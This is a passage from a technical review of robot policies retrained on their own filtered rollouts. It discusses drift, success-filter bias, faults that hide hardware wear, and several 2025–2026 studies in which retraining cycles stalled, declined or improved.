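Training data can include bad actions even when the success labels are correct, because each label applies to a whole episode. If a robot drops a test tube, picks it up and inserts it, the episode is labelled a success, and behaviour cloning then trains the next policy on the drop as well as the recovery.

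In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One worked on site, resetting scenes and calling for help when a robot was about to fail, and the other then took control remotely and corrected it. Training on these rescues made the policy better at recovering from errors, and its own rollouts came to contain many mistakes followed by recoveries. Training on whole rollouts would have reinforced this pattern and slowed the robots down, even though most attempts succeeded.

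The developers use a vision-language model called VLAC-CUT to estimate progress through a rollout and cut it into four kinds of segment. They keep segments that make progress or recover from an error, and discard segments that are idle or lead to failure. For the dropped tube, the training data would still cover the tube lying on the table and the actions that pick it up, but the next policy would not be trained on the actions that dropped it. Cutting idle segments also removes the extra hovering frames that a slow policy adds to the mixture.

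To train VLAC-CUT, annotators marked progress at points along each video, with negative values for states worse than the start. The researchers deliberately included failed grasps, drops and recoveries, since public robot datasets contain mostly successes. They tested the model on 3,515 held-out records:

- It judged correctly whether the final state was a success 84.3% of the time.
- It was much better at recognising successful endings than failed ones, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90% and 61%.
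- In ranking short transitions, its average precision was 96% for progress and 39% for setbacks.

Setbacks are probably rare in the test data, which would lower the last figure, and the best competing method scored only 22%. Still, VLAC-CUT is weakest at spotting the moments it is meant to remove, so it must miss some harmful actions.

The full procedure nevertheless worked well on four laboratory tasks, with final success rates of 80–95%. The results of the first two rounds fit the diagnosis. On the beaker-in-refrigerator task, successful completions per hour rose from 10 to 19 and then to 42. The first round raised the success rate but made attempts slower, because the policy had learned to recover from mistakes. In the second round, attempts also became faster.

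Zhai and colleagues also compared their method with training on the same number of human rescues and no rollouts. Adding the cut rollouts multiplied the gain in success rate by 1.5 to 3. This shows the combined value of the rollouts and the cutting. Separating the two would require a comparison with *uncut* successful rollouts. The training mixture contained equal parts of cut rollouts, human rescues and the original training data. If the original data were all demonstrations, about two-thirds of the mixture came from humans, which is enough to limit drift by itself.

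### Scoring outcomes that never happened

Some developers select actions before the robot tries them. A video world model predicts what the camera would see if the robot carried out a candidate action, and a reward model scores the predicted video. This saves robot time, but errors in either model can distort the score. Picking the highest-scoring candidate amplifies these errors, because a candidate is more likely to be picked when its score is too high.

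Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured this in simulation, where they could also execute every candidate and see what happened. For each of 384 test situations, they had an existing short trajectory and four alternatives generated by a VLA, each at most eight commands long. A reward model scored the imagined videos, and the highest-scoring candidate replaced the existing trajectory.

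In 219 (70.6%) of the 310 replacements the reward model proposed, the new trajectory was worse than the one it replaced. The average quality of the selected data still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on the researchers' scale, so the good replacements must have gained more in total than the bad ones lost.

The researchers then trained an auditor to recognise candidates with inflated scores, using past cases with known predicted and real outcomes. A replacement now had to beat the existing trajectory by a clear margin and pass the audit. This left 111 replacements, of which 59 (53.2%) were worse. Average quality hardly changed, because the stricter selection also rejected some good replacements.

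The policies trained on the audited data still did better. Averaged over three training runs, they succeeded in 76.3% of simulated trials, compared with 73.3% for policies trained on the existing trajectories and 74.2% for those trained on the unaudited choices. The gains are modest, and training the auditor requires real executions. More than half of the accepted replacements were harmful by the researchers' measure.

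In this method, the imagined videos influence only the choice of action. The dataset stores the trajectory the robot actually executed, so an impossible outcome can't become training data. The reward model picked the best candidate 33% of the time when given imagined videos and 51% of the time when given recordings of the executions.

A test on a physical robot arm scored recorded videos instead of imagined ones. From 60 groups of five attempts, the audited method chose 47 that completed the task, and the reward model alone chose 45. The gap was wider for completions without collisions, unnecessary recoveries or other faults, at 42 to 35. In one pair of block-pushing attempts, both reached the goal, but one hit an obstacle on the way. A detector that checks only the final position would accept both.

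### A mitt that wears out during the day

Even with a perfect detector, changes in the physical setting could still affect the dataset. After switching to the oven mitt, Mirchandani and colleagues trained a policy on 200 demonstrations and ran it without further training for 600 attempts in a day. Its success rate fell significantly over several hundred rollouts, then returned to its original level after the mitt had gone unused for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling had gradually deformed the mitt. They note that lighting, surface textures and camera positions can also shift during collection.

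The policy was fixed, so retraining can't have caused the decline. In the rollout formula, π stayed the same while the starting states ρ, and probably the physics P, changed. A developer who looked only at the success rate might have blamed the policy and collected more data to fix it.

Filtering also hides part of such a change. If success fell from 80% in the first 300 attempts to 40% in the last 300 (invented figures), two-thirds of the accepted rollouts would come from the first half of the day. The next policy would be trained mostly on rollouts with the fresh mitt and have less data on the worn mitt, where attempts fail more often.

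Resets also cause problems. About once per 100 rollouts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of the robot's reach, so the researchers tied a string to it that let the robot pull it back. Mirchandani and colleagues estimate that even a 1% reset failure rate requires a person to keep watch. The reset procedure also determines where each episode begins, so changing it alters the starting states in the data even if the policy and the task stay the same.

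### When nobody resets the scene

In the earlier example, the conveyor set where each box started. In a home or a shared workspace, an episode often starts wherever the last one ended, so the policy's actions determine the next starting state. The effects of selection and of policy errors can then build up in the starting states as well.

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation, using reinforcement learning to train two public VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on 16 pick-and-place tasks. The tasks shared scenes, so an object that one task left in an awkward place was still there for the next. The researchers varied how often the simulator reset the scenes.

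| Scene reset after | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Success during training was highest just after each reset and then declined. Objects scattered further with every task until some were out of reach, and then the robot could no longer succeed and the learner received no useful signal.

Part of the problem was the arm's starting position. The VLAs had been trained on demonstrations that mostly start from a standard arm position, but without resets the arm started each task wherever it had stopped. Returning it to the standard position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32. With this arm correction in place, also resetting the scene whenever an object fell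 off the table or out of reach raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64% in the 32-task condition. However, the simulator provides the exact position of every object, while a real robot would have to detect such situations with its cameras.

Scattered objects also helped the policies by widening the training data's coverage. SpatialVLA succeeded in 64% of trials with overlapping objects after training with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55% after training with a reset for every task. OpenVLA improved from 55% to 59%. Both models also got better at completing several tasks in a row.

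These experiments used reinforcement learning, which learns from failures as well as successes. Filtered behaviour cloning would discard the failed attempts in scattered scenes. Most accepted rollouts would come from the first few tasks after a reset, so the loop would lose much of the extra coverage and the developers might not notice how untidy the robot leaves its workspace.

### People who adapt to the robot

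A household also changes in response to a robot. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, consider robots that learn a person's routines by watching and then help without being asked. Earlier researchers often tested such robots against recordings of people living without one. Those recordings no longer match the home once the robot starts to help, because its actions change where things are and what the person does next. A wrong guess may also create work for whoever has to undo it.

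Patel and Chernova therefore built a simulation in which a language model simulates a person who adapts to the robot. Methods that had done well on fixed recordings performed far worse, and some created more work than they saved. The result supports the general argument, but nobody in the study lived with a robot, and real families may adapt differently from the simulated person.

A retraining loop risks collecting its data from a household that has adjusted to one particular policy. Suppose a robot often drops mugs when it picks them up from the back of the counter, and the family learns to leave them at the front. The robot's success rate rises even though the policy hasn't improved. The new rollouts contain few mugs at the back, so the next policy may handle them even worse. This weakness would rarely appear in the data until a visitor who doesn't know the custom left a mug at the back.

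### Retraining around a fault

*Physical AI* argues that different causes of drift need different remedies. If a robot clearly sees a new kind of cap and keeps failing to open it, more demonstrations or a revised policy may help. If its camera mount has come loose, the mount needs repair and recalibration. Retraining after every decline in performance risks teaching the policy to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. The monograph does not measure this effect, but it follows directly from selecting rollouts for success.

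In another invented example, a robot grips small parts with a random sideways error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 mm. A grip works if it lands within 3 mm of the centre, so the robot succeeds 68% of the time. Then the camera mount slips, and every part appears 4 mm to the right of its true position. The robot now aims 4 mm too far right, and its success rate drops to 36%.

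An attempt still succeeds if random error pushes the gripper between 1 and 7 mm to the left of its aim. The successful attempts land 2.9 mm to the left on average. A success filter keeps only these attempts, and behaviour cloning treats the leftward error as the correct response to the image. After one cycle of full replacement, the next policy has learned nearly three-quarters of the correction. If its errors follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the accepted attempts, it succeeds 91% of the time.

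After a technician tightens the mount, the policy still aims 2.9 mm to the left of where each part appears, and success falls to 52%. If the technician had tightened the mount before retraining, the same cycle would have produced a policy that succeeds 94% of the time.

In a fleet, one robot's fault can also cause errors on healthy robots. If developers pool rollouts from this robot and from others with undamaged mounts, the training data pairs similar images with two different corrections. A policy that averages them will miss to the left on the healthy robots and to the right on the faulty one. Demonstrations recorded before the fault pull the policy back towards the original aim, which reduces the error on the healthy robots but leaves the faulty one performing badly.

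Compensation also makes success look normal again, which removes the warning that would have prompted a repair. Meanwhile, the mount keeps loosening or the gripper pads keep wearing, and the policy has to keep adjusting until no correction is enough. *Physical AI* recommends recording the intended action, the robot's measured response, and the hardware and software configuration with each outcome. In the camera example, the joint sensors would show that the arm went exactly where the policy sent it, which would rule out the motors but not identify the mount as the cause. Developers would need a separate calibration check to find the cause, such as having the robot locate a marker at a known position.

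Even repair may be the wrong remedy. For example, a policy retrained on the afternoon's rollouts would have adapted to the deformed oven mitt, but the mitt would have recovered its shape by the next morning.

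## Experiments in which added rollouts stalled or did harm

A policy retrained on its own rollouts may succeed no more often than before, succeed less often, or do the task in fewer ways. These outcomes are easy to confuse because most experiments report only a success rate, which can rise even as the policy does the task in fewer ways.

### One batch of rollouts against a few more demonstrations

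Mirchandani and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots to measure how much rollouts add to a small set of demonstrations. Their seven tasks were the real nut and tape tasks described earlier, the simulated square nut, and four simulated household tasks from LIBERO, a public collection. For each task they ran a cycle of filtered behaviour cloning, drawing half of the training samples from demonstrations, and tested every policy in 100 real or 200 simulated trials.

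The table shows the success rates, with the number of demonstrations or added rollouts in brackets. The third column has the largest batch of rollouts for each task.

| Task | Few demonstrations | The same, plus rollouts | More demonstrations, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can into basket | 16.5% (2) | 45.5% (100) | 54.5% (5) |
| Book into caddy | 40.5% (2) | 33% (100) | 51.5% (5) |
| Stack bowls | 50.5% (2) | 54% (100) | 83% (5) |
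| Mug onto plate | 58% (2) | 82.5% (100) | 79% (5) |
| Square nut onto peg | 15.5% (10) | 16% (500) | 44.5% (50) |
| Tape onto hook (real) | 44% (20) | 46% (320) | 80% (50) |
| Nut onto peg (real) | 44% (50) | 64% (probably 250) | 53% (100) |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the rollouts raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and the extra demonstrations by about 25. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that a little more human data helps more than even ten times as much autonomous data. The clearest real-robot example is the tape task, where 30 more demonstrations raised the success rate to 80% and 320 rollouts left it almost unchanged. But rollouts did slightly better than extra demonstrations in the mug task and 11 points better in the real-robot nut task.

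Larger batches of rollouts hardly helped. Mirchandani and colleagues also tried smaller batches of 40 to 100 rollouts, and the average gain was again about 10 points. In the tape task, the policy succeeded 55% of the time with 40 rollouts and 46% with 320. These counts include only successful rollouts, so the robot had to make more attempts than they show. A policy that succeeds 16.5% of the time needs about 600 attempts to produce 100 successes, while an operator can get a better result by recording only three more demonstrations.

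Choosing the rollouts more carefully made little difference. Giving extra weight to unusual states helped a little in some settings and hurt in others. An offline reinforcement-learning method that learns from failures as well as successes did no better than filtered behaviour cloning. The most useful information in the failures was their starting positions. When operators recorded new demonstrations from those positions, the policy improved more than it did with the same number of demonstrations from random positions. Rollouts collected near the failures' starting positions gave no such benefit.

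Rollouts helped more when the researchers changed the scene before collecting them. They started with 50 demonstrations of the tape task and added 50 successful rollouts in which the tape began outside its usual area. Success rose from 80% to 90% in the usual area and from 13% to 23% outside it. In another test, adding 50 successful rollouts with a roll of a different colour raised success on that roll from 27% to 51%. The first policy could already handle some of the new cases, and its successes there broadened the next training mixture. The gain still took human effort, because a person had to arrange the new cases.

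### A pretrained policy that did not improve

All of these policies learned a single task from scratch, and the paper does not establish whether large-scale pretraining would change the result. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained VLA that came before π0.7, to move a chess king between two squares named in the instruction, such as e4 and a5. The task requires precision because a grasp a few millimetres off centre topples the king.

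Their rollout experiments took place in simulation, with demonstrations from a scripted expert. The script imitates a human operator by misjudging the target, detecting the remaining error after a delay and correcting it, at a different speed in every episode. These mixtures therefore contained no human data.

In the smaller of two experiments, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations made 1,000 attempts. Its success rate was about 32%, so the filter would have kept roughly 320 rollouts. Kripner and Straka then trained the original π0.5 on the demonstrations plus the rollouts, using several methods, and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 trials.

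| Added to the 1,000 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% |
| Successful rollouts only | 32.9% |
| All rollouts, with advantage labels | 30.0% |
| All rollouts, labelled as success or failure | 29.8% |
| Corrected rollouts, with advantage labels | 34.7% |
| Successful corrected rollouts only | 28.9% |

An *advantage label* marks whether a stretch of behaviour went better or worse than expected. A second model, the value function, predicts how much progress the robot should make from each frame. If the robot's progress over the next second is good enough compared with that prediction, the frame gets a positive label. The policy takes the labels as input during training, and at test time Kripner and Straka set the label to positive. The method comes from RECAP, whose own results are in the next section.

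Kripner and Straka found no improvement beyond the noise in the evaluation. Filtered behaviour cloning was 3 points ahead in the table and 2 points ahead after longer training. If the trials are treated as independent, the 3-point lead has a 95% interval from about −1 to +7 points. The result is compatible with a small gain, but not with one as large as the 10-point average in Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks. Kripner and Straka trained each policy once, so some of the difference could also come from chance variation in training, which the interval doesn't cover.

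More demonstrations did raise success with the longer training, from 32% with 1,000 to 40% with about 3,200 and 60% with 10,000. The second experiment started from the 10,000-demonstration policy and added 10,000 rollouts, again without gain. Training on success and failure labels gave 46% success, against 48% for demonstrations alone after the same number of updates.

Kripner and Straka trained a policy on data labelled as success or failure. It succeeded in 30% of trials when given the success label, 26% with no label and 24% with the failure label. The policy had learned to distinguish good data from bad, but the success label only brought its performance back to the level of a policy trained without the rollouts.

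For the corrected rollouts, an automatic coach monitored the simulation and handed control to the scripted expert whenever the king tilted, a grasp missed or a topple looked imminent. Training on this data with advantage labels raised success from 30% to 35% on the harder of two test schedules, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On the easier schedule, the same policy succeeded less often than the baseline, 46% of the time compared with 50%. Adding small corrections learned by reinforcement learning to the frozen policy's commands did not help.

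This is limited evidence against RECAP because Kripner and Straka left out the original method's pretraining with advantage labels and replaced its human corrections with the script. The experiment shows that a large pretrained model does not guarantee a gain from rollouts. But it covers only one task, and each variant went through a single cycle, so it can't show what would happen after several cycles.

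### Narrower behaviour

In the chess experiments, Kripner and Straka also plotted the gripper's path from above and found that their fine-tuned policies varied less than both the scripted expert and the human operator, in simulation and on a real arm. These policies had trained only on demonstrations, so the narrowing had begun before any rollouts entered the data. In the grasp-angle example, the standard deviation was multiplied by 0.9 to represent this kind of loss. The plots support a factor below 1, but not 0.9 specifically, because Kripner and Straka did not calculate the spread.

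*SIME* (2025) reports an experiment in which a policy attempted a task ten times from each starting state. For about 91% of starting states, all ten attempts succeeded or all ten failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers infer that the policy tends to repeat the same approach from a given start.

The researchers again saw little variety in the policy's approaches when they ran 100 attempts from one starting state. Several distinct approaches appeared after they added a form of exploration that encourages them. Matching outcomes alone wouldn't prove a lack of variety, since ten different approaches could all succeed from an easy position.

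Such repetition makes a large batch of rollouts less useful. Ten successes from one starting state may be near-copies of each other, which would help explain why 320 rollouts of the tape task were no better than 40. A success filter also tends to keep or discard all the attempts from a given state. More attempts from a state where the policy always fails add nothing to the filtered dataset.

For the two real tasks, Mirchandani and colleagues compared plots of the demonstrations, the first policy's successful rollouts, and the successful rollouts of a second policy trained on both. The starting positions that led to success became more concentrated near the middle, especially in the tape task. The robot's paths to the object became straighter and more alike, as did its motions when placing the object at the end.

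The plots show only samples of successful attempts, 20 for the tape task and 50 for the nut task, and the researchers calculated no measure of spread. Success nevertheless rose in both tasks after this cycle. Mirchandani and colleagues think the policy became a little more reliable near the middle of the range, which would make successes from the middle more common. Straighter paths may also be better if the operators' detours were hesitations. In these tasks, behaviour narrowed without any visible loss, but the trials did not test whether the robot could still use another approach if its usual one were blocked.

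### What further cycles did

Mirchandani and colleagues ran more than one cycle on some tasks, replacing the old rollouts each time and keeping the mixture half human.

| Task | Demonstrations | First policy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can into basket | 2 | 16.5% | 45.5% | 60% | 78% | |
| Soup can into basket | 5 | 54.5% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% | |
| Book into caddy | 2 | 40.5% | 40% | 37.5% | 44% | |
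| Book into caddy | 5 | 51.5% | 64% | 74.3% | 72% | |
| Square nut onto peg | 10 | 15.5% | 17% | 13% | 21% | 18.5% |
| Square nut onto peg | 50 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Tape onto hook (real) | 20 | 44% | 55% | 50% | | |
| Nut onto peg (real) | 50 | 47% | 57% | 46% | | |

In the first row, a policy that began with two demonstrations reached 78%, well above the 54.5% that five demonstrations gave without rollouts. A policy that began with five reached 84% after one cycle and did not improve in the next two. Performance on the book task improved for two cycles when the policy began with five demonstrations, but hardly changed when it began with two. Both real tasks improved in the first cycle and slipped in the second.

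This levelling off is compatible with the earlier calculation for a half-human mixture, in which the variance of the grasps nearly stopped changing within three cycles. If the training data stop changing, a policy trained on them is unlikely to keep improving. The comparison is loose because the calculation concerned variance, while the table reports success. Gains on real robots do not always end after one cycle. In *VLAW* (2026), filtered behaviour cloning improved a VLA over two iterations of real-world collection, with 50 rollouts per task category.

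Success fell most clearly in the square-nut task with 50 demonstrations, from 44.5% to 35%. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that the problem arises when the nut has to go over the peg. They call this a *bottleneck state* because every successful attempt must pass through it and only a narrow range of actions works there. A slight difference between the operator's actions and the policy's would do no harm while the arm crosses open space, but it could make the nut miss the peg, and such differences could grow over several cycles.

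To check this, they measured an intermediate stage. In the later cycles, the robot moved the nut in at least 94.5% of trials but completed the whole task in only about 35%. They report that the rate for this stage rose as the rate for the whole task fell. The failures therefore happen after the robot first moves the nut. The researchers did not compare the recorded actions near the peg across cycles, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. A poorer grip earlier in the episode, for example, could also cause failures at the peg.

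The decline is less certain than it looks from the steady series of numbers. With 200 trials per policy, chance alone could just about produce a fall of 9.5 points. The paper also gives a success rate of 38.5% for the mixture in cycle 1, but 61.5% for what seems to be the same mixture in its comparison with fine-tuning. If the higher figure is right, the first cycle helped. Chance could also explain the decline in the real nut task from 57% to 46%, since each figure comes from only 100 trials.

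#### Five cycles with a growing bank

*Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that ran for five cycles and kept the data from all of them. The aim was for a VLA to pick up objects in simulation without disturbing others nearby. While the policy controls the arm, a safety module uses exact information about the scene to calculate how it would change each command to keep the gripper away from protected objects. The arm still executes the policy's command, but the system logs the module's version as a possible training target, much as DAgger records an expert's action.

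Much of the dataset, which the researchers call a failure bank, records successful behaviour. Each record is one control step, and in the banks from all five cycles, 56–62% of the records are steps from successful episodes where the module proposed no change. Even when the module proposed a change, the training target is often the policy's own action. After two cycles, only 709 of 6,535 targets (about 11%) contained a real correction. The rest were the policy's own actions, although the training gave less weight to steps where the module had proposed no change.

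The bank grew from about 3,700 records after the first cycle to 22,700 after the fifth. Cui and colleagues collected the rollouts in a task with a mango and tested the policies on a similar task with an onion, so the results measure how well the training carried over. They tracked two quantities:

- *Success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task within the time limit.
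- *Policy-induced cost* adds up penalties for contact with protected objects or for knocking them over, after removing any cost already present at the start. It averages over all trials, including failures. Because the penalty accrues at every step, one long scrape can cost more than several brief touches.

The success rate peaked after cycle 2, then fell and partly recovered. The cost was lowest after cycle 3, then rose and fluctuated. The policies from all five cycles still did better than the original on both measures. In a related comparison on the onion task, training on the two-cycle bank raised success from 65% to 89%.

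A peak at cycle 2 is weak evidence that later data did harm. The test used 50 starting states, and with that many trials a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 10 points. On a harder task with an apple, the original policy succeeded 8% of the time, a policy trained on the first cycle's bank 34%, and one trained on the two-cycle bank 36%. Cui and colleagues therefore do not claim that a larger bank improves success.

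Another control on the apple task, closer to filtered behaviour cloning, trained only on successful episodes. Its success rate averaged 8.4%, almost the same as the original policy's. The full method averaged 34.2%, and 19.3% with the corrections set to zero, so the corrections explain only part of the gain. The successful episodes came from the easier mango task, which may be why training on them helped so little with the apple.

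In a separate experiment with moving obstacles, success fell from 86% after the first cycle to 70% after the second (p = 0.04), though both policies had the same number of training updates. Neither result differs reliably from the original policy's, so the results show a decline between cycles but don't prove that the loop made the original policy worse. The cause is unclear. The researchers checked whether the policy had begun to fail in different ways or the safety module had intervened too rarely, and found support for neither explanation.

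### Why these results do not show collapse

None of these experiments shows a robot policy collapsing over many cycles. Few could have shown this, because most ran for only a few cycles under conditions that limit drift, and the researchers measured little besides performance.

| Study | Most cycles | What limited drift | Evidence about behaviour besides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirchandani and colleagues | 4 | Demonstrations made up half of every mixture | Plots of starting positions and paths after one cycle |
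| Kripner and Straka | 1 | All demonstrations stayed in the data, and training restarted from π0.5 | Plots of gripper paths |
| Cui and colleagues | 5 | Training restarted from the same model in every cycle | Contact cost, and the distance of actions from the original policy's |

Cui and colleagues came closest to measuring drift over several cycles. Before accepting a new policy, they used a fixed set of held-out records to check that its actions had not moved too far from the original policy's. All five policies stayed well within the limit, but the limit applies to the average change in an action, so the check could miss a loss of variety around that average. The check also included a prediction loss, which was lowest at cycle 4, just as the contact cost began to rise again.

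To detect collapse, researchers would have to measure coverage and action spread in every cycle, which nobody did in these studies. Success rates are a poor substitute, as the example of the two packing strategies showed.

The number of cycles can be misleading too, because a run with many cycles may include few attempts. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) set up filtered behaviour cloning to run for 20 cycles of 20 attempts each. Each cycle trained on all the successes so far and started from the previous policy, which leaves fewer safeguards than restarting from the original model. But the whole run involved 400 attempts, fewer than the 600 or so that the weakest soup-can policy needed for a single cycle.

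## Experiments in which repeated cycles kept improving

The loops in the previous section trained each new policy on little besides the old policy's own behaviour. Other researchers have added something the policy could not supply, such as human judgements of speed and quality, an outside check on each action, or starting positions that no operator set up. Their loops did better, though most ran for five cycles or fewer and some for only one.

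### Value estimates and human corrections

RECAP's labels brought no gain in the chess study, but the method worked much better in its original form. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso on real robots.

As in the chess study, the training data include failed episodes, and every action carries an advantage label. A person first marks every episode as a success or a failure. The value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, so −400 means 400 steps to go. Failed episodes carry a large extra penalty. The *advantage* of an action compares the predictions before and after it:

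A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

The −50 is the cost of the 50 steps, which take one second on these robots. Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go, and a second later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If it drops the box and the second prediction is 450, the advantage is −100. (These numbers are invented, and the real system rescales its values to lie between −1 and 0.)

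Actions above a threshold get a positive label. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the rollout data in each cycle was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the positive share to about 10%. Once a policy nearly always succeeds, a success filter keeps almost every rollout, but these labels can still separate fast work from slow work.

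Advantage labels also avoid one bias of success filters, which keep few rollouts from difficult starting positions. The advantage measures how an action compares with the value function's estimate for that position, so a good grasp of a box near the edge of the conveyor can get a positive label even if most attempts there fail. The failed attempts are also labeled and kept, so the training data still covers the edge.

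Action spread has less protection. At run time, operators ask the policy for positive actions, and by Bayes' rule

π(a | o, positive) ∝ π(a | o) · P(positive | o, a)

This has the same form as the equation for the success filter, with the chance of beating expectations in place of the success rate. If two grasps are equally reliable but one takes longer, the slower one gets fewer positive labels, so the robot uses it less and the next batch of rollouts contains fewer examples of it. Amin and colleagues measured success and speed but not the variety of the robot's behaviour.

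In some tasks, operators also watched the robot and took over when it went wrong. RECAP labels all of the operators' actions as positive, on the assumption that people always correct well. But Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the episode, that corrections vary in quality, and that they can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the policy solutions it would not find alone.

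The table compares the results with those of a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Cycles | Data collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 2 | 300 rollouts per cycle, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% after cycle 1 |
| Box assembly | 2 | 600 rollouts and 360 episodes with corrections per cycle | Throughput fell, then rose to about double |
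| Espresso | 1 | 414 rollouts and 429 episodes with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry | Not stated | 450 rollouts and 287 episodes with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |

In box assembly, the success rate rose in both cycles even though throughput fell in the first, so attempts must have become slower. Zhai and colleagues saw the same pattern in their first round. The box loop would have looked like a failure if judged by its throughput after one cycle.

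The T-shirt run is the clearest evidence that a loop can improve without corrections. People still judged every episode, but all the new actions came from the policy. A second laundry experiment is harder to interpret. The goal was to stop the robot from folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and success reached 97% after two cycles of 600 episodes. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

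Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the T-shirt data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression gives more weight to actions with a high advantage and largely ignores the rest, much like a success filter. The resulting policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the RECAP policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also did much worse than RECAP. The comparison suggests that labelling poor data works better than discarding it, but the weighted policy started from a model that had never seen advantage labels, while RECAP uses them from pretraining onwards. Kripner and Straka skipped pretraining with these labels in the chess study, which may be one reason their labels had so little effect.

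### An outside judge of each action

Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, use a second model to guide the robot during data collection. Before each episode, a general vision-language model looks at the camera image and the instruction and draws a path for the gripper on the image. At each decision, the robot's policy proposes five short sequences of actions. Software projects them onto the image, and the robot executes the one that stays closest to the path. The researchers then fine-tune the original policy on the successful episodes.

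The vision-language model adds information about how the task should go, but this can only influence a choice among the policy's own proposals, which Zhang and Shah acknowledge as a basic limit. The model can't select an approach that the policy never proposes. If the policy proposes a useful approach 10% of the time, at least one of five independent proposals will contain it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). In their simulated tests, using more than eight proposals brought no further benefit.

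Fine-tuning on 656 of these rollouts raised success by an average of 9.7 percentage points across four simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from the block-stacking task, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks gained less than 4 points on average. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy's proposals vary more when it is uncertain, which gives the judge more to choose from.

On real robots, they compared these rollouts with human demonstrations. For each of four tasks, they fine-tuned policies on 20, 30, 50 or 100 episodes from one source or the other and tested each policy 20 times. Policies trained on the two sources performed about equally well. With 50 episodes, the policy trained on rollouts put a carrot on a plate in 70% of trials, against 65% for the one trained on demonstrations. For picking up a computer mouse, the figures were 65% and 60%. For inserting a marker,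 the two success rates were within 5 percentage points of each other at every dataset size.

Each of those 5-point gaps is a difference of one trial, because each policy was tested 20 times. The true difference in any one comparison could be about 30 points higher or lower than the measured one. The agreement across all 16 comparisons is better evidence, and pooling them would reduce the margin to about 7 points if the trials were independent.

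The result is still very different from that of Mirchandani and colleagues, who found a few extra demonstrations more useful than a hundred or more rollouts. The difference may be due to the judge or to the starting policies, which were large pretrained VLAs rather than small networks trained on one task. To separate these two effects, Zhang and Shah would have to fine-tune the same VLA on an equal number of ordinary successes collected without the judge. They also ran only one cycle. Each further cycle would pull the policy towards the paths that one vision-language model selects, and the policy's proposals might become too similar for the judge to help much.

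### New starting positions

Grislain, Kappel and colleagues instead changed where episodes begin. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes their system, ORCHID, which they tested only in simulation. A planner generates eight images of how the scene should look as the task progresses, and a controller chooses actions to reach each image in turn.

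The main tests used CALVIN, a public benchmark with 34 tasks involving blocks, a drawer, a slider and lights. The first policy learned from 150 human demonstrations per task. In each cycle, ORCHID collected another 150 successful rollouts per task, added them to the data and retrained both parts from scratch.

A third of the new rollouts started from the simulator's standard positions. The rest started where an earlier episode had ended, with a new instruction, so the policy practised in scenes its own earlier actions had created. If one episode left the drawer open and a block on its side, the next instruction might be to push that block. Grislain and colleagues tested this choice with a version that fine-tunes the previous policy on the newest rollouts, keeping the number of rollouts the same.

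| Policy | Completes one task | Completes five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 83.9% | 29.2% |
| After one cycle, standard starts only | 88.5% | 15.1% |
| After one cycle, standard and replayed starts | 91.2% | 50.7% |

Without the replayed starts, the policy got better at the first task but much worse at a sequence of tasks. Testing only single tasks from standard positions would have missed this harm. This is the strongest controlled evidence in these studies that the choice of starting positions can determine whether a loop helps, although it covers only one cycle.

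ORCHID also limits the bias towards easy positions by making up to five attempts from each starting state and keeping only the first success. In the earlier conveyor example, boxes near the edge made up 34% of the accepted rollouts. With up to five independent attempts per box, the policy would succeed at least once with 97% of edge boxes and nearly all middle boxes, raising the edge's share to 49%. The correction would be weaker if repeated attempts tended to fail in the same way.

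The full system, which keeps all its data, improved in each of four cycles. The average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose from 2.69 to 4.42, while demonstrations fell to about a fifth of all episodes. The theory of accumulation predicts a slow loss of variety under these conditions, but four cycles are too few to tell whether that loss occurred.

A longer run used a simpler simulation with ten tasks and ten scripted demonstrations of each. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten cycles. Stacking did not improve because the first policy almost never stacked a block, so the filter had no successes to keep.

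#### Measuring the spread of starting states

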